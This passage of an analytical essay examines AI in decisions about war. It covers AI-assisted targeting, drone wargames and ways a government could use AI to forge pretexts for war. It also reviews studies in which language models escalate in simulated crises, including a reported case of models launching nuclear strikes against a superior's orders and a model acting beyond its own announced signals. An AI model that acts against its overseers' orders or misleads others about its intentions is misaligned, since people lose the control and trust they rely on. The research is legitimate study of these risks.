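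There is little experience against which to test these claims. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on using it for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

### Where the saved hours go

Targeting offers better evidence about what armed forces do with time that AI saves them. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven system, did work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The comparison doesn't measure how many mistakes they made. With savings on that scale, an army could assign 200 people to the job and have 180 of them only check the work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope that automating the tedious parts will free officers for work that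 needs judgement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a similar hope that, "in a perfect world", users will spend more time on matters such as compliance with the laws of war.

So far the Corps seems to have used the savings mostly to fire faster. Its artillery has become so responsive that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect it to run out of shells quickly unless AI speeds up resupply as well. They would also like to shorten the 72 hours that American staffs spend planning each day's air missions. Based on press reports and the military's own statements, they credit AI tools with helping to sustain the rapid strikes of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. They worry that commanders who see information move this quickly will underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement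 still needs.

Some strategists value AI mainly for its speed. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026), of the US National Defense University, writes that AI lets a force speed up commitment in ways that narrow an adversary's choices and "compress opportunities for political intervention". She presents this as a source of power, though she would still put people in direct control of decisions that risk escalation. Her account offers little support for the hope that AI would give politicians longer to think.

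Those who think AI can make these decisions more careful can fairly reply that all this evidence comes from fighting or preparing to fight. A gunner gains by firing before the target moves, but a cabinet considering whether to start a war often has no such deadline, so faster staff work needn't shorten its discussion. If software had finished Ostra's options paper at half past three instead of five, the prime minister could have used the extra ninety minutes to have the riverbank inspected, but she could also have ordered the attack immediately. Ensuring that the time went to an inspection would take more than better software, such as a standing rule that the cabinet won't approve force until someone has examined the site.

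### Rehearsing the enemy's reply

Peters wants the Pentagon to build models of Chinese decision-making, including profiles of leaders, China's presumed aims, the forces on each side and how much each side has at stake. Planners would propose an action and receive a list of likely responses. In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance that China responds with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance that it does nothing, a 10 per cent chance that it destroys the base on Guam with a nuclear weapon and a 2 per cent chance that it strikes Hawaii with one. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several.

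Such a list could be useful to planners, because staffs sometimes choose a plan and then assume the enemy will react in a way that suits it. They would find it hard to leave a 12 per cent chance of nuclear attack out of the briefing.

But nobody could tell whether 12 per cent was right. If the true chance of a nuclear reply were 12 per cent in each of ten such crises, the chance that all ten would pass without one would be 0.88 to the power of ten, or about 28 per cent. Ten crises without a nuclear reply would therefore be only weak evidence against the model, and the world has not had even one such crisis to learn from. Peters himself acknowledges a version of this problem in *Learning to Love the Bomb?* (Keay and Peters, 2025), where he and Keay say that any conclusions about limited nuclear war must be provisional because nobody has fought one. Probasco and colleagues add that researchers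 have adequately validated few military models other than those based on physics. If a language model playing China escalated more readily than Chinese leaders would, planners would also be rehearsing against an enemy that was too warlike.

A more modest use of AI, exploring how a crisis might unfold, seems easier to defend. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, a researcher describes running hundreds of simulated US–China crises on a language model supplied with military doctrine, historical cases and findings from wargames. "The goal is not prediction," he writes. "It is exploration." Such a simulation can show planners a route to disaster that they had overlooked, and they can then judge whether it is plausible. Peters's 2 per cent for Hawaii might likewise give planners a question to investigate, even if the number itself is worthless.

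### When nobody is on board

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Lin-Greenberg (2022) thinks much of the difference is explained by the fact that the drone had no crew. Losing a machine provokes less anger, and the government that lost it sees less need to cripple the forces that shot it down.

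Two real incidents differ in too many ways to prove this, so he designed wargames in which only the aircraft changed. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams, each acting as an American planning staff with 30 minutes to recommend a response. In the scenario, Katunia, an invented state in a territorial dispute with an American ally, shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was a similar aircraft with a crew of four, all of whom died.

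None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three teams that lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Their members joked about the loss ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), and one officer said that "we are not going to war over a Predator". An army colonel on one of the other teams said "the gloves are off". The teams that lost a crew still tried to limit the damage, and one settled on hitting a single missile site.

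If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike regardless, random assignment would put all three on the crewed side only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical conclusions, so he also surveyed 158 American officers. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike, and on average chose milder ones when the aircraft was a drone. This held even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft survived, so the deaths can't be the whole explanation.

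The games had other limits. Civilian leaders, who usually decide whether to retaliate, might weigh public opinion more heavily than the players did. The games did not include a response from Katunia, and nobody has tested whether officers elsewhere would react as these Americans did. A Predator also has a human pilot on the ground, so the results concern the absence of a crew rather than the use of AI. They are still relevant to AI because it could let armed forces replace crews on many more missions. The price of the aircraft may not change the reaction much. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump remarked that "we had nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyber attack.

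Lin-Greenberg accepts the obvious objection that a government that risks no lives will take more risks. The research he reviews found that American presidents, officials and voters were all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. In a talk reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he called this a moral hazard and said he expected conflicts to become more frequent but generally less intense. Restraint also encourages the other side to attack drones. In another wargame, he found that players were more willing to shoot one down when they expected no retaliation.

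Whether drones make strikes rarer overall depends on how often they are lost as well as how often a loss leads to strikes. Suppose a country responds with air strikes half the time when it loses a crewed aircraft, and one time in ten when it loses a drone. If it loses two crewed aircraft in a decade, it will launch one round of strikes on average. If it switches to drones, takes more risks with them and loses fifteen, it will launch one and a half. Nobody has measured the actual rates. Lin-Greenberg also expects countries to lose patience after repeated losses, sooner if their fleets are small.

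Defenders can answer that the important question is how many clashes grow into wars, and that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", as Lin-Greenberg puts it in MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. A government can then show resolve without killing anyone. This is a fair answer for reconnaissance flights but a much weaker one for armed drones, which protect only the side that sends them. If Ostra had patrolled the river with robots, shelling would have destroyed only equipment, and its voters might not have been very upset. But if Ostra's drones kill six soldiers in Vell, Vell's government faces all the pressure to retaliate that Ostra has avoided.

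### CSET's conditions for safe use

CSET accepts that AI can help commanders, subject to conditions in its 2025 report on decision support. Those conditions are written for military commanders, and it is unclear how many would also work for a cabinet deciding whether to use force.

Commanders should define the system's job by deciding when, where and for what purpose their staff may use it, and should change its settings as circumstances change. Probasco and colleagues, whose 2024 paper sets out the same framework, also want commanders to be able to withdraw a system. They are wary of chatbots sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because when a tool will answer any question, people are tempted to use it for tasks nobody has tested.

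The data must also support the conclusion, so someone has to test a program in local conditions before anyone relies on it. The wording of a result matters too. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same warning signs. A minister who reads the second version can ask how many cases there were, and for a war between Ostra and Vell there might be three.

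CSET also wants operators to be trained thoroughly, people involved in lethal operations to take formal examinations, and whole units to be certified regularly. Each unit would have an officer responsible for AI who records faults and misuse. Probasco and colleagues propose publishing some of those records, partly so that a rival is less likely to mistake a malfunction for aggression. The published records might provide some of the evidence that the new US–China channel will need.

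The rules on scope, data and wording would suit a cabinet well, but certification would suit it much less because ministers rarely decide about war and will not take an exam beforehand. Governments could at least train the analysts who brief ministers, and run exercises in which the system gives ministers a confidently worded wrong answer.

For now, the conditions are only advice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action.

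## The case that leaders choose wars and then find their reasons

Both cases so far assume a government that would rather avoid an unnecessary war. Some political scientists doubt that this is usual. They think leaders mostly decide on war first, often well before the public hears about it, and then look for an incident to justify the decision. If they are right, a faulty microphone on Ostra's riverbank matters less than whether the prime minister already wants the dam, and AI is a new tool she can use to get it.

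History supports the claim that leaders choose their wars. *Untied Hands* (Reiter, 2025) argues that crises almost never escalate into inadvertent wars, because governments prefer to keep the freedom to back down. According to a summary by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the book finds essentially no instances of inadvertent escalation and notes that states rarely let computers start wars. That record is a poor guide to the risk of a flash war. Reiter's work also supports only part of the view that leaders choose wars and then find their reasons, because he has argued that elected leaders seldom deceive their countries into war.

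### Why absolute monarchs gave reasons

In *War Manifestos*, Hathaway, Holste and colleagues (2018) collected more than 350 documents from 1492 to 1945 in which one sovereign publicly set out the legal case for fighting another. Most of the rulers who issued them were absolute monarchs who did not face elections, and the law let a victor keep what he had won whether or not his cause was just. Louis XV of France gave his reasons in one manifesto even though he began it by declaring that kings answered only to God.

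Hathaway and colleagues think these rulers had several audiences. Subjects supplied the soldiers and the taxes, and they might stop obeying a king who no longer seemed to rule by right. Allies could refuse to help in an unjust war, because the law of the time released them from their treaties. Other states might join the enemy, so in 1528 the Bishop of Würzburg begged his fellow nobles to stay out. Rulers also had to satisfy their own consciences. Catholic kings confessed regularly, and theologians considered waging an unjust war a mortal sin.

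A public accusation also gave the other side a chance to answer it. Hathaway and colleagues count the letters about the *Caroline* as an example. In 1842 the British envoy regretted that his government had not apologised at once, and Webster declared the matter closed. A ruler who wants war rather than redress must find a reason to reject such an answer.

The manifestos are good evidence of what rulers expected others to accept, but they don't show that the rulers or anyone else believed the reasons given. Rulers could also go to war without issuing one. Hathaway and colleagues found none from the European powers between 1802 and 1815, when Napoleon's wars were devastating the continent.

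Leaders now have far fewer acceptable reasons for war than they did then. Of the 332 manifestos and replies that the team analysed, 72 per cent claimed self-defence, but 51 per cent cited a broken treaty and 28 per cent an inheritance. In 1700 Peter the Great complained about the prices his entourage had paid in Riga. A king could support many such claims with a document or a family tree. A government that wants to act without the Security Council now usually has to claim that an armed attack has happened or is imminent. A leader without a good reason therefore needs an event, and software can forge the recordings, images and sensor data that an event would leave.

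### Who can still refuse

Ostra's prime minister needs several groups to go along with the war. Parliament can vote against it or refuse to pay for it, and voters can remove her later. Allies can withhold ammunition or the use of their airfields. Her analysts, lawyers and officers can object, resign or talk to a journalist. These groups don't all need the same evidence. Twenty seconds of video may be enough for many voters, but an allied intelligence service will ask for the original file and compare it with its own satellite images.

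The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Why Leaders Lie* (2011) that elected leaders have more reason than autocrats to lie to their own people. According to the Cato Institute's *Why US Leaders Deceive Their Own People*, he reasons that elected leaders depend more on public support and are most tempted to lie when they want a war but have weak evidence of a serious threat. An autocrat needs fewer people's consent and controls more of the news, so he has less need to deceive the public but can do it more easily. He still needs generals and soldiers who are willing to fight, and he can't censor his allies' newspapers. A forged video might therefore be more useful to an elected leader, while a slanted intelligence briefing could help either.

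Lying to the public is also fairly easy. History News Network's *When Do Leaders Fearmonger?* points out that leaders control the intelligence agencies and that most citizens are inclined to trust a government whose main job is to protect them. Exposure may come too late to matter. President Kennedy and his advisers denied trading American missiles in Turkey for Soviet ones in Cuba, and the public did not learn the truth for more than thirty years. Leaders who exaggerate a threat usually believe that it is real, and they expect victory to excuse what they said to justify the war.

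### Shifting blame and overselling

In *Deceit on the Road to War*, Schuessler (2015) studied how Franklin Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and George W. Bush led the United States into the Second World War, Vietnam and Iraq. He distinguishes two kinds of deception. A leader who shifts blame hides that he is considering war and waits for an incident, or provokes one, so that the enemy seems to have left him no choice. A leader who oversells is fairly open about wanting to fight but exaggerates the threat. In Ostra, a prime minister who shifted blame would say nothing about the dam until somebody shelled a patrol. One who oversold would tell parliament that Vell's army could be in the capital within a month.

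Schuessler expects more blame-shifting when a war looks likely to bring heavy losses and many people oppose it. Roosevelt faced an organised anti-war movement and a divided public, so he looked for incidents in the Atlantic. Bush expected a quick victory and had broad support after the attacks of September 2001, so he could state his aim openly and exaggerate the reasons for it. Johnson had public support too, but thought it would vanish if the war went badly, and used a series of attacks to justify each step.

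Three scholars reviewed Schuessler's book in McAllister, Caverley and colleagues (2017), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 21*. Joshua Rovner objected that Schuessler never says how much opposition makes a leader switch from overselling to shifting blame, and that leaders usually do both. Schuessler agreed that all three presidents had done some of each, but thought it still mattered that Roosevelt had to wait for a pretext and Bush didn't. The historian David Greenberg pointed out that all three wars were American, that the book doesn't compare democracies with autocracies, and that it leaves out cases in which a president wanted to use force and gave up. Schuessler accepted these points and conceded that his evidence cannot show whether democracies deceive more than other regimes.

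### Reiter's objection

Reiter and Allan Stam observe that democracies tend to win the wars they start, and attribute this to a "selection effect". Elected leaders must win consent before going to war, so they choose wars they expect to win easily. Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, adds that open debate gives elected leaders better information, and that in the disputed cases the decision to attack had public and opposition support. When voters already want a war, their leader has little need to deceive them.

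Schuessler argues in *The Deception Dividend* that this selection sometimes fails. A leader who thinks the country must fight an enemy it can't beat quickly may use deception to avoid a debate she might lose. Both accounts could be right, since Reiter and Stam describe what usually happens across many wars and Schuessler explains a few important exceptions.

They differ more seriously over whether deception created the support for these wars or merely accompanied it. On Iraq, Schuessler himself found that the public was ready to connect Iraq with terrorism before the Bush administration encouraged it to, which supports Reiter's view. On Vietnam, Greenberg thinks it is hard to know whether Johnson's deceptions raised support for escalation or existing support encouraged Johnson. The opposition's backing is weaker evidence than it looks, because opposition politicians often depend on the government's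 intelligence. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) concludes that open debate failed to challenge Bush's case even though information that undermined it was available at the time.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as deception. Schuessler includes spin and concealment, and finds few outright lies. Greenberg replies that by this standard presidents also deceive people when they promote a health care plan. If only fabrication counts, Reiter's claim that deception is rare looks much stronger. The distinction matters for AI because AI has made fabrication in particular much easier.

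### Four ways AI could serve a pretext

A government can use AI to fabricate the evidence, such as a recording of Vell's general ordering the attack. The fake would succeed only if it agreed with everything other people can check, or if the audience decided before anyone checked it. Vell might prove that the general was in hospital that night, or an ally's satellite might show no mortars on the far bank. A forged recording is therefore most useful when few outsiders have sensors nearby and parliament is about to vote.

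A minister who wants a frightening forecast can slant the analysis without forging anything, by asking her staff to keep rerunning the model with different settings. Suppose there are 12 defensible versions, each with a 15 per cent chance of predicting an attack when none is coming. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would predict an attack would be 1 − 0.85¹², or about 86 per cent. Versions of the same program share many errors, so the real figure would be lower, but still higher than the 15 per cent for a single run. She could also keep asking different human analysts until one gave her the forecast she wanted, but they might notice and resent it.

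This works only if the minister's staff can choose the settings and nobody outside sees the forecasts they threw away. A rule requiring the software to log every run and allowing a parliamentary committee to read the log would make it much harder. The minister may also deceive herself and make an honest mistake because of her own wishes. Schuessler allows that Bush and his senior aides may have believed the faulty intelligence on Iraq.

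A government could also use autonomous systems to produce a real incident and then exploit it. Ostra might fly drones past Vell's main radar every night until somebody fired at one. This would work only if Vell reacted, the reaction looked unprovoked, and people in Ostra cared. Losing a drone might not be enough, as Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest. An incident with deaths would work better. If Ostra's automatic guns killed a few soldiers in Vell and Vell fired back, Ostra's government would have a genuine attack to report and no forgery to hide. It could call the first salvo a malfunction, and only the guns' settings and the orders behind them might show otherwise. The method is therefore hard to expose, but it is also hard to control, because Vell might do nothing or reply with far more force than Ostra wanted.

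Finally, a leader can use a machine's authority to support a claim. "The warning system puts the chance of an attack at 87 per cent" sounds more neutral than "my defence minister thinks they will attack", even if the defence minister chose the system's settings. This would work only if members of parliament believed that the system was accurate and that nobody had tampered with it, and if secrecy kept them from finding out how it reached the number. The claim would be less persuasive if the system had already raised a famous false alarm, or if the opposition could send its own experts to examine it. Afterwards the leader could also blame the software, but might not need to. Jonathan Caverley, another of Schuessler's reviewers, reads Schuessler's cases as showing that voters punish leaders for losing wars rather than for lying about them.

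Forged evidence and a manufactured incident would best suit a leader who wants to shift blame, because she needs an event. A leader overselling a threat needs only an alarming estimate. A slanted model can supply one, and a machine's reputation can make it more convincing.

### How many people a deception needs

One argument that AI will make pretexts more common is that fewer people would be needed to fabricate them. Staging an attack or forging a file of evidence by hand takes technicians, translators, drivers and officers, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. If each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, a plan that needs 100 people has a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of going ahead in secret. If software cuts the number needed to 10, the chance rises to 82 per cent.

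The calculation overstates the protection that large numbers gave. A careful organiser picks loyal people and tells most of them very little, so the 100 might include only ten who understood what they were doing. Those who do understand may have reasons to keep quiet. Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, admitted that he initially supported the Iraq war partly because experts had incentives to support it "to retain political and professional credibility". Officials with careers to protect may find it even harder to object than outside experts like Gelb.

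Automation also requires new people to build the model, supply it with data and maintain the computers, and they may work for a company rather than the government. Computers keep records that an investigator can find later, unless someone deletes them, and that person could then reveal the deletion. A government that runs its own copy of a widely available model avoids some of this risk of exposure. Forging a recording of one general's voice, however, may now take only two or three people.

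A refusal stops a plan only if the person who refuses is hard to replace. A government that needs the one forger who can imitate Vell's military documents has to persuade him, but if a program can do the job, the government can proceed without him. Automation may also mean that an analyst who would have noticed that the explosions didn't sound like mortar fire never hears the recording. This effect of automation seems more important than its effect on the likelihood of leaks, because a leak usually comes afterwards, when the army may already have crossed the river.

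Even so, having fewer people who could leak matters much less for overselling a threat, because overselling need not depend on secrecy. Kaufmann's study of Iraq suggests that a government can exaggerate a threat while the contrary evidence is in plain view.

### Whether a determined leader needs evidence at all

If the public is frightened or angry enough, leaders can win its support with a weak case and don't need an expensive forgery. The public was already inclined to agree with both Bush and Johnson. In 2017 Schuessler wondered whether American politicians still needed even "a minimal respect for the truth". If they don't, they have no reason to use AI or any other means to make their deceptions convincing.

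But the public can still withhold its consent. Roosevelt concluded that no speech of his could unite the country behind a declaration of war on Germany. Barack Obama backed away from bombing Syria in September 2013 in the face of widespread opposition, even though the chemical attack that had prompted the plan was real. His retreat supports the reply that leaders can't simply do as they like. It also suggests that even excellent evidence may not be enough to win consent, so a convincing forgery might also fail.

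AI would therefore make the most difference when a leader is just short of the support she needs. Suppose Ostra's prime minister needs 101 votes in a parliament of 200. If 150 members already support her, she doesn't need a forged recording, and if only 40 do, a recording probably won't win her enough votes. If 95 do, she has to persuade six more, who may be undecided because they want better evidence. They might ask for the original file, or for a week to have someone examine it.

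The pretext also has to stay believable for as long as the prime minister needs their support. Support for the Vietnam war fell sharply as the war went on and the death toll rose. If she expects to hold the far bank by Friday, she may not mind if experts expose the recording as fake a month later. If she expects a long war, she has to worry about what her soldiers and allies will do when they find out.

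## Do language models escalate more readily than people?

A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Researchers have put such models in charge of imaginary countries, or asked them what real countries should do, and counted how often the models chose force. Some of the games ended in simulated nuclear war. These results are a major reason to fear that a model advising Ostra's prime minister would lean towards fighting. But only one of the main experiments also tested people in the same crisis, and its results were mixed.

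### Eight countries run by one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earliest tests. Copies of a single model governed eight invented countries, loosely based on real ones, for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. Some games began with an invasion, some with a cyber attack and some with no incident. Rivera and colleagues sorted the 27 possible actions by severity to calculate an escalation score.

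The researchers tested five models, all long since replaced: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without an incident. The countries tended to arm against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers, although most of the models produced some.

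Even the game with no opening incident began with tension, because some countries were described as wanting to change the world order. Rivera and colleagues warn that the details of their prompts probably affected the results. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether eight human governments would have kept the peace.

Newer models have produced similar results. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering. Some launched nuclear strikes against a superior's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

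### The experiment with human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 people who had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds. The people formed 48 teams and played advisers to the American president in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. On the first move, they recommended how an American carrier group should treat a crowd of Chinese militia boats and whether it should use a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice. It misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan what to do next.

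GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o went through the same crisis separately, in 80 games each. In each game, one copy of the model wrote out the discussion of an imaginary six-person team and then gave the team's choices. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon, though only for automated targeting. Lamparth and colleagues measured overall aggressiveness by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions in a game from the number of aggressive ones. Asking the models to write longer discussions made their choices more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, which implies that they had been less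 aggressive than the experts without the longer discussions, but it tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts.

A more direct comparison covers only teams that de-escalated on the first move. Among the experts, 65 per cent of these teams turned to aggressive action on the second move, against 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The margin of error for the experts runs from 50 to 78 per cent, so the difference between them and GPT-4 could easily be chance. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o suggest that those models were somewhat more likely than the experts to turn aggressive after de-escalating.

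When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's orders to GPT-3.5's briefing, it fired at the Chinese boats more often, even though the orders were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. The researchers told the models in some games that every player on a team was a "strict pacifist" and in others that every player was an "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in what the teams did. The imaginary advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue.

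This weakens the case for building models of individual Chinese leaders, which Peters favours. A planner can learn little about a particular leader from a model that plays pacifists and sociopaths in much the same way. The models tested were old, however, and Lamparth and colleagues suggest that adapting a separate model for each player might help.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a longer and more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

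On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose both a public signal of what it would do and the action it actually took. Both sides moved at the same time. They picked their actions from a ladder of 30 options: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and ten nuclear ones. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions.

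Because he kept signals separate from actions, he could measure bluffing. GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had announced on about three-quarters of turns, and Gemini did so on half. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time for minor steps, but in the middle range of the ladder, where nuclear threats begin, 70 per cent of the time it went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced, and its opponents learned to ignore its threats.

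The game also included accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the rules would replace it with one that was one to three rungs higher. The side that had the accident learned about it, but its opponent saw only the resulting action. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider explaining them to their opponents, but none did, and the opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. A government that used a model to draft messages for the new US–China incident channel would need it to explain such accidents.

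### What the deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, Payne told the models that the game would end after 12, 15 or 20 turns. The results between different models, leaving out the three games in which a model played itself, were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
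| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour the most when given a deadline. Without one, it usually held back even as it lost ground, apparently because there was always another turn to recover. With a deadline, it eventually faced certain defeat if it held back. On the last turn of a contest over mining rights, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it fired a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 (forward deployment of nuclear weapons) without a deadline to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning) with one.

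Payne's results appendix shows that Claude behaved almost the same in games with and without deadlines, even though its win rate fell from 100 per cent without them to 33 per cent with them. Its average action was 187 on the ladder without deadlines and 198 with them, while GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200. Claude lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2, partly because it mistook its opponent's restraint for weakness. In one of them, Claude was close to total victory with two turns left, but GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

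GPT-5.2 played only 12 games. If chance alone had spread its six wins over them, all six would fall among the deadline games about once in 33 times. The bigger problem is that the deadline games also used different scenarios. One briefing warned that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another said that defeat would destroy the country's political system and that "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines concerned the loyalty of allies and the rise of a rival power. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. He says that in earlier rounds, without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 had held back even when told to expect a nuclear attack. That supports his view that the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

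The finding is still a useful warning about testing. Some decisions about force have to be made by a deadline, and a defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in slow-moving crises would have judged it safe, perhaps too timid.

### Nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of games?

Press headlines reported nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the tournament's games. Payne's paper uses that figure for two different measures. In the overview of results, it is the share of games in which both sides reached at least nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. In a later passage about the nuclear taboo, the norm against using such weapons at all, it is the share of games with "tactical nuclear use". Both could be right, because 95 per cent means 20 of the 21 games.

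The second count includes every game in which a side reached 450, a single tactical strike, or higher on the ladder. Two of the higher rungs, 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities, so the count can include games without a nuclear strike. According to Payne, states made such threats three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games in which nobody fired later, the number with actual use falls from 20 to 17, or 81 per cent. His tables also count outcomes after the accident rule was applied, so in some games a side may have reached 450 or higher without choosing to.

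The headlines were therefore more accurate about nuclear use than the signalling figure suggests, but most of this use fell far short of all-out war. A side reached all-out war, the top rung of the ladder, in three games, and two of those were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule raised the first by one rung and the second by three. Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text and the appendix explain that it did not. Gemini alone chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the game whose briefing predicted an imminent enemy attack.

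The scoring favoured escalation too. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that launched everything could win outright unless its opponent did the same on that turn. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The result is less puzzling under these rules, because a concession brought no reward and lost territory to any opponent who did not concede as much. Human players who had worked out the scoring might also have avoided concessions.

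No people played Payne's game, so it can't show whether they would have escalated as readily as the models did. He cites Lamparth and colleagues as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than experts, but they concluded only that models can be more aggressive. He also compares the games with the real world, where no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. He acknowledges that this record may partly be luck. The leaders involved would also have had to live with the results of their decisions, unlike models or wargame players.

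### Asking for advice one question at a time

In a game, a model's own tendencies are hard to separate from the effects of its opponent's behaviour and the scoring. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions given to many models, avoids this problem. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has produced two foreign policy benchmarks with Scale AI, a company that also works on military decision systems for the American government.

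Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They varied the countries in the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they used to test seven models. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

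For the second benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. The models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers repeated every question five times and shuffled the options each time. They collected about 380,000 answers, including answers to questions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

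Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Random choice would select each of the five options 20 per cent of the time. All the models therefore recommended nuclear use far less often than random choice would, but GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which recommended nuclear threats most often, did so at about the random rate.

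The models' choices depended heavily on which state they were advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited these policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

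These results appear to contradict Payne's. One reason for the difference is that each of his games offered many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it, well short of the 81 to 95 per cent he observed. The rest of the difference presumably comes from his briefings, his scoring and the way one side's escalation provoked the other's. A model that looks safe when it answers a single question could still be dangerous in a long crisis in which officials consult it every few hours.

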